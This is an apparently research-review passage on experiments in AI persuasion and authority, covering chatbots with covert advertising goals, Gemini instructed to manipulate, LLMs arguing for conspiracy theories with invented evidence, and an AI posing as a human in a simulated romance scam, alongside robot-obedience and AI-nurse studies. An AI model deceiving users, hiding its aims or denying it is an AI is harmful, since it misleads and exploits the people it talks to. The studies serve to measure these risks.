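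When the chatbot had to hide its intentions, its advantage over the search page fell from 39 percentage points to 18. An AI that has to avoid detection must hold back, so people's vigilance can limit its influence even when they notice nothing. But so few people noticed what the more forceful chatbot was doing that an advertiser would have little reason to restrain it.

Warnings and labels reduced the share of readers who chose a sponsored book by about 6 percentage points. This difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a reduction of about 12 points. Knowing about a bonus had a clearer effect on participants in Oktar and colleagues' study. This may be because the advisers in that study only recommended a card, while a chatbot gives reasons that readers can judge without trusting it. Readers may also have seen no harm in a sponsored book that suited them.

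Inattention probably also plays a part. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 29 of the 60 participants whose chatbot disclosed its advertising neither noticed the disclosure nor clicked on it, 27 noticed it, and four clicked for more information. But about 18 people asked the chatbot about the adverts or told it to stop, and one accused it of being a paid spokesbot. The problem also exists outside AI. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024) cites research in which most people failed to recognise native advertising, meaning adverts that imitate the articles around them.

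It is less clear whether the persuaded readers were worse off. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone $1 in place of the book, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest, but we would also expect it if randomly chosen sponsored books were as good as the others. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of readers who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among readers who had seen the labels all along, which suggests that many of them had not registered the labels. The experiment compared the chatbot with a search page, so it does not show whether a human bookseller would have persuaded more or fewer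 people.

### Covert goals in finance, politics and health

The largest set of experiments comes from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people, covering three topics in Britain, the United States and India. Participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, considered a policy such as police use of live facial recognition, or compared two invented food supplements. They gave an initial view, and about two thirds then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told one version of the model not to deceive participants or make up information, and told the other to use manipulative tactics. The remaining participants, the control group, read cards that also favoured one side.

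The table shows how many people switched to the side that the AI or the cards favoured, out of those who started on the opposite side.

| Topic | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI with a covert goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the version without manipulative tactics did no better than the cards. This was partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive. The researchers presented them as reviews by members of a focus group, while the cards for the other topics gave analysts' views or summaries of search results. People may find the apparent experience of other customers as convincing as an AI's arguments. The experiments had no human persuader, so the cards are the closest available substitute for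 a human comparison.

Telling the AI to manipulate people changed its behaviour but did not reliably make it more successful. In the policy conversations, 30% of its responses contained at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 9% when it had only the covert goal. The two versions still changed about as many minds. Across all topics and outcomes, the manipulative version did significantly better in only three of twelve comparisons, two of them in health. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, while attacks on another group and attempts to sow doubt about other sources were correlated with more. These correlations may not be causal. For example, the AI may have turned to fear or guilt when a conversation was already going badly. An AI model counted the cues, and it agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples but matched people's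 judgements on only 57% of borderline ones.

This result fits Sabour and colleagues' finding that an AI given a hidden aim and a list of tactics swayed people no more than an AI given only the hidden aim. Teaching people to recognise pressure and flattery may therefore offer limited protection, because an AI can do most of its steering with ordinary one-sided argument.

Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants whether they thought the AI's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was about 3.8 in finance, 3.6 in policy and 2.9 in health. People were most suspicious in health, where the AI was least effective, as we would expect if motivational vigilance protects them. But participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health, which could explain both their suspicion and the AI's weaker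 effect. Every AI in these studies had a covert goal, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people would have trusted an honest one more.

Responses in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit money or take another practical step on health and policy, though fewer became more convinced of their initial view. The researchers conclude that results on AI manipulation from one region may not apply to another. But these comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they could reflect general differences in how readily people donate or sign a petition.

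### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Most of these experiments concern choices between options that researchers invented. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied beliefs that people already had some thoughts about. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure of and rated its truth from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory without revealing its instructions. The AI was allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. Automated fact-checking classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

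| AI model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the AI could lie, arguing for the truth did not consistently change beliefs more, on average, than arguing against it. Costello and colleagues deliberately recruited people who were unsure, so this fits Jones and colleagues' finding that being right hardly helps an AI persuade such people. The largest changes, however, were more common when the AI argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

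Participants did not see the misleading AI as more biased. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than those of the AI that argued against the theory, and the AI itself as more collaborative, perhaps because it supported an idea they already found partly credible. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after talking to the misleading AI, and by 0.37 after talking to the other AI. The difference is small, and a pooled analysis of all four experiments in the same paper found the opposite, with better ratings and slightly more trust for the AI that argued against the theory. It is safer to conclude that misleading people did not noticeably reduce their trust in AI than that it increased it.

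Telling the AI to use only accurate claims cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds. In 15% of these conversations it failed to argue for the theory, often because it ended up arguing against it while presenting the facts. But it still persuaded some people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Checking each claim separately gives a listener little protection against this. In the fourth experiment, the protection came from the developer's training rather than from the listeners. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and people who talked to it ended up believing them 14 points less.

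After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably given them false information, and a second AI rebutted its claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the misleading conversations. The damage was therefore reversible, at least when the correction came immediately and addressed every false claim. People misled outside the laboratory would seldom get such a correction. Participants were also surprisingly willing to let a second AI change their minds just after learning that the first had probably deceived them.

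People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. When the AI argued against a theory, the share who would publish a post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for a theory, the share rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to share doubtful claims because being wrong could harm their reputation. If so, a social norm against spreading falsehoods still restrains people whose private beliefs an AI has changed.

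People who trusted AI more were easier to sway in either direction. So trust affected how readily they accepted the AI's claims, but there was no sign that it affected how well they chose which claims to accept. Frequent AI users were harder to sway, contrary to Maynard's speculation that heavy users might be more vulnerable.

### AI and human manipulators compared

Unlike the earlier experiments in this section, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether an AI manipulates people better than a person does. The experiment simulated a romance scam, in which a stranger builds a close relationship with the victim over text messages before asking for money. For a week, 22 participants chatted on WhatsApp with two partners. They believed both were human, but one was an AI told to deny being one. Both partners followed a trust-building plan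 that the researchers based on real scammers' manuals.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46%) complied with the AI's request, and about four (18%) complied with the human partners' request. Participants also rated the AI higher on emotional trust and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. One participant described the AI as a very good listener.

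The comparison favours the AI in several ways. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their job, whereas professional scammers have months of practice and often work under threat of violence. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity tool, which some people may have found more useful. Only about six more people complied with the AI's request, so the choice of app could account for much of the difference. The evidence that people felt closer to the AI is stronger than the evidence that they would do more of what it asked.

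Some participants did become suspicious, usually because their partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them accepted its explanations. When it forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful. One participant asked whether it was using AI to write its answers and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. They had explained away the earlier signs because they thought the AI was a person, and its excuses would have been reasonable from a person.

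Other comparisons involve persuasion without a scam. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Schoenegger and colleagues in which AI models could persuade more effectively than political consultants or people paid to persuade. They have more skill or motivation than the fellow participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment, so AI's advantage does not depend only on weak human opponents. But a persuader may succeed by giving better evidence, so these comparisons do not show that people are worse at detecting a hidden motive in an AI than in a person.

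### Short conversations and longer contact

These experiments probably overstate the danger. Participants had little to lose, so they had less reason to be careful. They had also agreed to talk to the AI, whereas someone outside an experiment can close the window, search for reviews or ask a friend. Akbulut and colleagues forbade participants to leave the browser window so that nobody could discover that the organisations were invented. Research participants can also reasonably expect that the researchers will not let anyone steal from them.

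The results partly support this sceptical view, because effects on opinions were often larger than effects on actions. In the policy studies, the more manipulative AI persuaded 49% of its opponents, compared with 31% for the cards. But only 15% of its listeners gave money to a matching cause, compared with 12% for the cards, and that difference could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues' experiment is the main exception, since readers actually received the books they chose, although the worst result of a poor choice was still only a book they didn't want.

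A real manipulator has more time to influence someone than a short experiment allows. In Gressel and colleagues' experiment, an AI kept up a false identity for a week and ended with more trust than a human partner. Participants rated their partners only at the end, so we can't tell whether trust grew during the week. Sabour and colleagues found a hint of growing influence in the emotional problems, where harmful shifts became somewhat more common from the first scenario to the third, but this could be chance and did not happen with purchases.

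Jones and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that a good record makes an adviser's later falsehoods more persuasive. An AI with a hidden aim could exploit this by giving honest advice until it could gain from lying. Romance scammers already do something similar, using faked feedback to make their bad advice look reliable. Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed 145 people from inside the scam industry, report that victims see early profits on a fake investment platform and can often withdraw real money.

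Scammers also look for lonely and trusting people and drop those who keep expressing doubts, so an experiment on ordinary volunteers may understate the risk to the people scammers continue to target. However, in Costello and colleagues' study, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, which suggests that long experience with AI in general does not make people less vigilant. A long relationship with one AI might, but to test that, researchers would need to measure people's trust in it from the start and see whether they still notice when its advice begins to serve someone else.

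## Experiments in which the AI has rank or professional standing

Most of the AI systems in the experiments so far were advisers that people could ignore. Other systems are given rank or professional standing. Companies such as Uber use software to instruct and penalise their workers, and a developer can present a chatbot as a nurse.

Rank and professional standing are different kinds of authority. A manager has the right to give orders, and an employee can obey one without believing it is wise. A doctor has the standing of an expert, and patients usually follow her advice because they believe it. People who receive an order need to ask whether the speaker may give it and whether it would be wrong to carry it out, while those who receive expert advice need to ask whether the title reflects real knowledge.

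### Milgram's experiment with a robot in charge

The best-known evidence on obedience between humans is Stanley Milgram's experiment at Yale, published in 1963 and described in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). Forty men aged 20 to 50 each played a teacher. Two actors played the experimenter and a "learner" who pretended to be another volunteer. Whenever the learner made a mistake, the experimenter told the teacher to give him a stronger electric shock. The shocks were fake, but the teachers did not know that. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) reports that 26 of the 40 gave all 30 shocks, although the experimenter had no special power to enforce his orders.

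*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) compared 20 people who received orders from a robot to press buttons on a shock generator with 20 who received them from a professor. In both groups, 90% pressed all ten buttons, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*. The two people in each group who refused stopped between the seventh and ninth buttons.

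Equal rates do not prove that the robot had as much authority as the professor. With groups this small, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. For ethical reasons, the researchers stopped at 150 volts, a third of the way up Milgram's scale. Hardly anyone had refused either authority by then, so a difference had little chance to appear. Participants may also have been obeying the university that put the robot in charge rather than the robot itself.

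A chatbot has no body, which may make people less likely to obey it. Dolinski tested 40 people in each of four versions of the procedure and found that they obeyed more when the experimenter was physically present. But in an experiment by Schneeberger and colleagues, participants obeyed an animated instructor on a screen as much as a human instructor on a video call. Each instructor asked people to do up to 18 increasingly embarrassing tasks, such as galloping like a horse, and about 45% of participants completed them all.

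### Boring work under a robot

People are less likely to obey a robot than a human when the task is tedious. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues had participants change the extensions of computer files by hand, in batches that grew from ten files to thousands. The researchers told participants twice that they could quit at any time. The session ended after 80 minutes or once a participant had objected five times. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, 86% of participants supervised by a human in a lab coat worked for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% of those supervised by Nao, a small, childlike robot.

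McClurg (2025) notes in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* that participants also protested significantly more to the robot than to the human experimenter. Cormier and colleagues suggest that people may assume a robot is malfunctioning when it asks for something odd, or may see a person as the real authority behind it. In either case, people are judging the source of the request, which gives them a reason to refuse that they would not have with a human experimenter.

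The robot's appearance seems to matter little. *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) compared Nao with a disc-shaped robot and a computer server fitted with lights. Between 38% and 50% of participants obeyed each machine to the end, and the researchers found no effect of the machine's body. They suggest obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has.

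A more recent version found a smaller gap. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) used a larger humanoid robot, Pepper. According to SWPS University, 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a human. Participants changed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the human. They averaged 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the human, but a few very slow workers probably distort the robot figure, since 224 files at 82 seconds each would take about five hours.

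Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, gave human and robot coaches the same script. This largely ruled out one explanation for the gap, that a human can argue with people who want to stop while a robot can only repeat a few phrases. Sixty people practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images. The first four times they asked to move on to a test, the coach urged them to keep practising, in words adapted from Milgram's. After their first request, people kept practising for 21.5 minutes on average with the human coach, but for less than 10 minutes with either a Nao robot or a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner. They could move on whenever they insisted, and the scores on the screen showed they were already good enough to pass.

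| Task | Human in charge | Machine in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up to ten electric shocks | 90% obeyed fully | 90% (robot) |
| Doing 18 embarrassing tasks | About 45% | About 45% (animated figure on a screen) |
| Renaming files, 2013 | 86% | 46% (Nao) |
| Renaming files, 2025 | 75% | 63% (Pepper) |
| Practising after asking to stop | 21.5 minutes | 9.6 minutes (Nao), 9.8 minutes (Roomba) |

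We can't conclude from the table that people resist a robot's boring orders but not its orders to hurt someone, because the experiments differ in many other ways. For example, the shocks were over quickly, whereas the file task gave people 80 minutes to lose patience. To test this, researchers would need to have the same machine give the same people both kinds of order.

### Guards, punishments and evacuations

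Robots have also given orders in roles other than experimenter. In *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams placed a robot guard at the exit of a building. About 60% of people followed its instructions, although nobody had told them it had any authority. Those who obeyed thought the robot was less aggressive than those who disobeyed did. That may be why they obeyed, but the others may also have judged the robot more harshly after deciding to ignore it.

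People seem less willing to let robots punish. McClurg describes a study by Jois and Wagner in which people complied less with punishments administered by a robot and may not have accepted its right to punish. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes an experiment by Saunderson and Nejat in which the robot Pepper offered 32 people help with attention and memory tasks. Pepper had more influence as an assistant to a human experimenter than as the experimenter in charge of financial rewards and penalties.

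Other results conflict with this. McClurg cites a study by Sembroski and colleagues in which people were more likely to comply with a robot they thought had more authority than the experimenter. In another study, by Hou and colleagues, people working with a human and a robot were influenced more by whichever of the two had authority. The results may differ because "authority" covers different things. In Saunderson and Nejat's experiment, a robot in charge of the money had, or at least appeared to have, something to gain from being obeyed, while an assistant seemed to be on the participant's side. People may therefore have been responding to the robot's apparent motives, as vigilance theory would predict.

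Signs of status that make people comply with other humans can make them comply less with machines. People tend to comply more with tall people. In *A Matter of Height*, by Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), a robotic table rolled up to 44 students who thought their experiment was over and invited them to answer up to 300 more questions. They answered more for a table 95 centimetres high than for one 132 centimetres high.

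A robot that guides people out of a building in an emergency combines both kinds of authority, because it gives an instruction and implies that it knows where the exit is. Science in Poland describes research in which people followed a robot's directions during a building fire, even towards a dark room with no visible exit. They may have trusted the robot too much, but people in a smoky building have little time to check directions and can reasonably assume that whoever installed the robot tested it. To tell whether they deferred to a machine in particular, researchers would need to compare the robot with a human guide who gave the same bad directions.

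### AI supervisors

Four experiments with 1,701 people tested whether employees would follow an unethical instruction from an AI supervisor without a body. In the first, participants imagined being a personnel officer at a company that had to cut salaries. They proposed a cut for a single parent with a two-year-old. A human or AI supervisor, who also controlled their performance reviews, then told them to cut the salary by $4,151, more than for other employees, because single parents miss more work. Participants followed the AI's instruction less than the human's. The other experiments, including one with real incentives, supported this result.

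In six experiments with 1,642 people, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, found that people also follow an AI supervisor less than a human one when it recommends something good. The previous finding may therefore not mean that people have better moral judgement when a machine is in charge. In one experiment, participants imagined that their company was donating money for every step its employees walked, and a supervisor suggested 14,000 steps a day. The average weight of advice was 0.64 for a human supervisor and 0.45 for an AI. In another, the supervisor suggested 416 hours of environmental volunteering a year, and the weights were 0.67 for a human and 0.34 for an AI.

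The volunteering result is less reliable. The weights varied almost three times as much in the AI group as in the human group, so a few extreme values probably influenced the average, as can easily happen with this measure. Once the researchers accounted for participants' age, gender and familiarity with AI, the difference was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

People seem to have discounted AI supervisors' good suggestions as well as the order to cut Jamie's salary. If they had resisted that order because they saw that it was wrong, they should have followed an AI's good suggestions as readily as a human's. In signal detection terms, they applied a stricter criterion to AI supervisors, with no sign of better sensitivity. The comparison is indirect because the two sets of experiments used different scenarios. Refusing the "ethical" advice also wasn't always a mistake,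 since 416 hours is half of all the weekend hours that participants could have volunteered.

The researchers also disagree about why people discount AI supervisors. The experiments on unethical instructions suggest that people do so because they believe AI has less of a mind than a human does. Xu and colleagues instead emphasise the fear of being judged. Participants worried less that an AI supervisor would look down on them, and this partly explained why they followed it less. Making the AI more humanlike increased compliance. If Xu and colleagues are right, people obey a human boss partly to keep the boss's good opinion, and an AI supervisor would have less of that influence whether its orders were good or bad.

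However, participants who only imagine having a job cannot lose it. Real workers may care a great deal about a system's rating if it decides their pay, even if they care little about the system's opinion. Even if individual workers comply less with an AI, one system can give the same order to thousands of them.

### How far the robot results apply to chatbots

The robots in these experiments were far less capable than current conversational systems. In the 2013 study, a hidden operator chose Nao's replies, and the researchers explained the delay by telling participants that the robot needed "thinking time". Haring and colleagues' robots ignored any question they had no scripted answer for. A current chatbot could answer objections, offer reasons and adapt to the person. It could also persist, as GPT-5 did in Jones and colleagues' experiments. People might obey a machine with these abilities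 more than they obeyed Nao, and they might be less likely to think it was malfunctioning.

Other differences could make chatbots weaker authorities. People kept practising for an average of 15.6 minutes when Haring and colleagues' coaches were in the room and 11.7 minutes when the coach appeared on live video, a difference close to the threshold for statistical significance. A chatbot on a phone has no physical presence, cannot see whether anyone is working and usually has no institution backing its orders. Some users treat a chatbot as their master, but they have given it that position themselves, and the laboratory experiments did not test authority that users grant.

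The percentages from the robot studies are therefore poor estimates for chatbots. The more durable finding is that obedience depends on who appears to have put the machine in charge, and an employer or a hospital can give a chatbot that backing.

### Nurses, human and artificial

Experiments on professional standing keep the advice the same and change the adviser's title. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), 1,502 American adults read conversations in which someone sought health advice from a registered nurse (Nurse Dobson), an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The researchers registered their plan in advance and excluded anyone who could not say which adviser they had read about.

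In one conversation, a patient trying to lower their cholesterol asked whether to eat eggs, and in another, a patient with chest discomfort asked whether to go to the emergency room. Half of the participants read advice that matched common expectations, such as eating less saturated fat or seeking emergency care at once. The other half read surprising but accurate advice, such as eating full-fat dairy while cutting carbohydrates, or treating acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

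| | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | Patient should follow it (1–4) | Adviser's competence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 |
| Expected advice, all advisers | 3.46 | 3.40 | – |
| Surprising advice, all advisers | 3.12 | 3.12 | – |

Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message mattered more than the source. Their figures support this on the question of whether the patient should follow the advice, where the gap between expected and surprising advice (0.28) was almost twice as large as the gap between the human nurse and the two AI advisers (0.14 to 0.16). For credibility, the two gaps were about the same size.

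Participants penalised surprising advice about equally whether it came from an AI or a nurse. This is good evidence that people judge the content of advice from both in the same way. But the surprising and unsurprising advice were both accurate, so people doubted true statements because they were unexpected. Landrum told Dolan that the study did not test whether people can tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice.

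The penalty for surprising advice was more than twice as large for chest pain (0.48 points of credibility) as for diet (0.20). Landrum and colleagues suggest that people rely more on gut reactions when the stakes are high. However, the surprising advice about chest pain was also riskier to follow. If it is wrong, the patient could die of a heart attack, while an unnecessary trip to the emergency room wastes time and money. So even a careful reader who could not judge the medical facts would demand more evidence before accepting it.

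### What a title adds

Participants gave the AI nurse and ChatGPT nearly identical trust ratings, although the researchers had described the first as trained for health care and the second as a general-purpose tool. They may have ignored the title, or ChatGPT's fame may have raised their trust as much as the specialist label did. A human nurse's title is evidence of qualification because the law in many places reserves such titles for qualified people. A developer can give an AI any name, and an unfamiliar system called a nurse has no record to support it. Participants who gave the label little weight were therefore being sensible, whether or not they reasoned this way.

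People who are sceptical of medicine may be an exception. Those who agreed, for example, that they understand their health better than most doctors do rated the AI nurse as more competent than less sceptical people did, but they did not rate the human nurse as more competent. This loosely fits the idea that people turn to AI because they distrust humans, but the correlation was only 0.18, which explains about 3% of the variation in ratings, and the sceptics did not rate ChatGPT any higher. The researchers had not predicted the result, and Landrum told Dolan that it needs to be replicated.

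Professional titles can also mislead people about work that humans and AI do together. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compared advice attributed to a physician, an AI chatbot or a physician working with AI. Landrum and colleagues cite it as evidence that people are suspicious when AI is involved in medical advice. Yet the paper also describes earlier research in which physicians rated an AI's answers to medical questions as better and more empathetic than human physicians' answers when they didn't know who had written them. An AI label can therefore make people discount advice that experts would prefer if it were unlabeled.

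### Moral advice

According to the machine heuristic, people will resist machines most on moral questions but also think them less biased than humans. Landrum and colleagues' participants read a third conversation, about whether a woman should freeze her eggs to have children later, which bears on both predictions. Some versions of the advice were neutral, some stressed starting a family and conceiving naturally, and some stressed personal freedom.

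Neither prediction was well supported. Participants again found the human nurse more credible, but the adviser's identity mattered no more here than in the conversations about diet and chest pain. They did not think the AI advisers were less biased than the nurse, although the researchers had expected them to. Most participants saw little political bias in any of the advice, so the supposed neutrality of machines had little chance to matter. Egg freezing is also partly a medical question, and people might accept a machine's advice more readily on such a question than on a purely moral one.

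Xu and colleagues found that people resist ethical recommendations from AI, which fits the first prediction better. But their study did not include ordinary work instructions for comparison, so participants may have been resisting an AI boss in general. In Maier and colleagues' experiment on charitable giving, people trusted an AI conversation partner with no rank more than a human adviser. Resistance to moral advice from an AI may depend on whether the AI is acting as a boss or a helper.

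### Following a group of machines

A group can influence people even if none of its members has rank. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same obviously wrong answer, and many gave that answer too. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) reviews attempts to repeat this with robots, which have had mixed results. Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity to robots, but Salomons and colleagues did, using a different task and more interaction. In a study by Vollmer and colleagues, children followed the robots but adults tended to resist.

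Following a group is often reasonable, because several independent people are less likely to make the same mistake. Suppose that Maria has to choose between two cards, that each looks equally good to her, and that three friends who are each right 70% of the time independently recommend the same one. The probability that they are right is

P = 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%

If the three advisers are copies of one AI model that always gives the same answer, the second and third add no information, and the probability stays at 70%. A person who treats the copies' answers like the answers of three friends will be too confident, even if every copy is honest.

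Sasaki and Inaba tested a subtler kind of group pressure, in which people watch an AI being persuaded. In text chats, an AI agent based on GPT-4.1 tried to persuade 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. In three of the four groups, a second agent called Yuu joined the chat as another target of persuasion and raised doubts at first. In two of these groups, Yuu announced halfway through that it was convinced, while in the third it stayed unconvinced. Some participants chatted with Yuu beforehand to get to know it.

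| Yuu's role | Shift towards healthier eating, compared with an unconvinced Yuu (five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Convinced, after a friendly chat | +0.63 |
| No Yuu | +0.36 |
| Convinced, without a friendly chat | +0.20 |
| Unconvinced, after a friendly chat | 0 |

People with an unconvinced Yuu shifted significantly less than people who faced the persuader alone. People also shifted more when a friendly Yuu was convinced than when it stayed unconvinced, but neither group with a convinced Yuu differed significantly from the group without Yuu. The evidence is therefore weaker for the suggestion in the paper's title that people follow an AI they see being persuaded. A sceptical AI companion can make people harder to persuade, which would protect them from a manipulator but could also put them off good advice, as it did here.

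Participants' willingness to accept the advice also jumped in the same turn as Yuu's change of mind. But they rated their willingness only after the chat, while looking back at each message, and the researchers had already trained them to recognise when an agent was being persuaded. Both the retrospective rating and the training may have led them to report a change that matched Yuu's.

Yuu's conversion was not evidence about healthy eating, because the researchers had decided in advance when it would happen. When a friend changes her mind after hearing an argument, the change is some evidence that the argument is good. An agent that a developer has instructed to change its mind will do so no matter how weak the argument is. To check for this, people need motivational vigilance towards the companion as well as the persuader, since the same company may control both.

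## Experiments in which an AI acts for another person

Suppose Maria wants to buy her neighbour's used car, and he has an AI agent answer buyers' questions. The agent writes to her that the car has never been in an accident. The neighbour is the principal, the person whose interests the agent serves, and the agent is his proxy. Maria is the recipient, who has to decide whether to believe the agent.

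The claim could be false because the neighbour told the agent to hide an accident, or because the agent invented the claim although he had been honest with it. Maria therefore has to judge both the man and the machine. If each is reliable 90% of the time, independently of the other, she can rely on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the agent's claims. If one turns out to be false, the probability that the neighbour misled her is

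P = 0.1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 53%

If he had written the message himself, knowing the car's history, a false claim would have been a lie and Maria would have known whom to blame. With a proxy, he can blame the software. He then has less reason to stay honest for the sake of his reputation, unless buyers hold him responsible for whatever his proxy writes. A proxy could also make him more honest, for example if it refuses to lie for him.

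### Bargaining with players labelled as AI

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested whether people treat others worse when they think an AI is playing. The analysis covers 2,234 people in the United States, who played in groups of three for ten rounds.

In each round, a group had 12 points to divide. Players moved around a grid on which each cell stood for one way of dividing the points, and a deal became final once at least two players had stayed on the same cell for ten seconds. Anyone outside the deal got nothing. A point was worth 25.5p at the start of the round and lost value steadily until it was worthless after two minutes. One round, chosen at random, determined each player's bonus. Players could not send messages.

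All the players were human, but each player's screen marked the two opponents as "Human" or "AI". The researchers assigned these labels regardless of how anyone played. Players did not know their own label, so those marked as AI could not behave as they thought an AI would, or ask for more to compensate for the label. Some groups read that the AI players were autonomous agents trained on human gameplay. Others read that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent.

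| Groups with both labels | Labelled Human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Included in the final deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when included | £0.996 | £0.873 |
| Opening offer from a player labelled Human (points) | 3.33 | 2.39 |
| Opening offer from a player labelled AI (points) | 3.23 | 2.58 |

The opening offers come from players who faced one opponent labelled AI and one labelled Human. Overall, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than those labelled Human. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the gap to worse terms in the deals that AI-labelled players joined, and the rest to their being left out of deals. Even when all three players accepted the deal, those labelled AI earned about 12p less. The gap was almost twice as large in groups with two players labelled Human as in groups with two labelled AI. It showed little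 sign of narrowing over the ten rounds, even though the "AI" players were people and presumably played like everyone else.

Players labelled Human earned £0.160 more per round than those labelled AI when the AI was described as autonomous, and £0.148 more when it was described as a delegate. The gaps were similar, although people might treat a delegate more fairly if they know that a low offer takes money from a person. Failing to find a difference between the two descriptions is weaker evidence than an equivalence test showing that any difference is too small to matter.

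The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest difference that mattered was 0.20 standard deviations, or about 7.1p per round. The test required the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within 7.1p of zero. The interval ran from a penalty 7.2p smaller for delegates to one 5.7p larger, so the test narrowly failed (p = 0.051). Calling the AI a delegate might therefore reduce the penalty by nearly half or increase it by about a third. The result also depends on which standard deviation the researchers use to convert the threshold into pence.

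Players may have made low offers because they thought an AI would settle for less, or because they cared less about treating it fairly. The experiment cannot separate these motives. Either way, the low offers were not a defence against deception, since nobody in the game made a claim that could be true or false. The low offers also did not clearly benefit the people who made them. In deals between two players, people kept an average of 5.37 points with an AI partner and 5.26 with a human one, a difference that could be due to chance.

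### A norm for machines that divide money

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that fairness, trust and cooperation also fell in two-player games with 3,552 people when language models could make players' decisions. People may behave this way because of a social norm about how to treat machines, out of self-interest, or because of a guess about how the machine will respond.

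*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) isolates the norm with a method that the economists Krupka and Weber introduced in 2013. Participants rate how socially appropriate an action is on a four-point scale, and earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common one among other participants. Someone who sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money, but expects others to disapprove, is therefore more likely to earn the bonus by rating it inappropriate. The ratings are direct evidence of a norm because they measure what people believe others approve of, rather than their own opinions, which an ordinary survey would ask for.

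The first experiment used the Dictator Game, in which one player divides £10 and the other must accept the division. A representative sample of 1,153 British adults rated how appropriate each of the 11 possible whole-pound splits was. About half of them read that the player had delegated the decision to a language model. Both groups rated an equal split the most appropriate, although the researchers had expected people to demand a more generous split from a machine.

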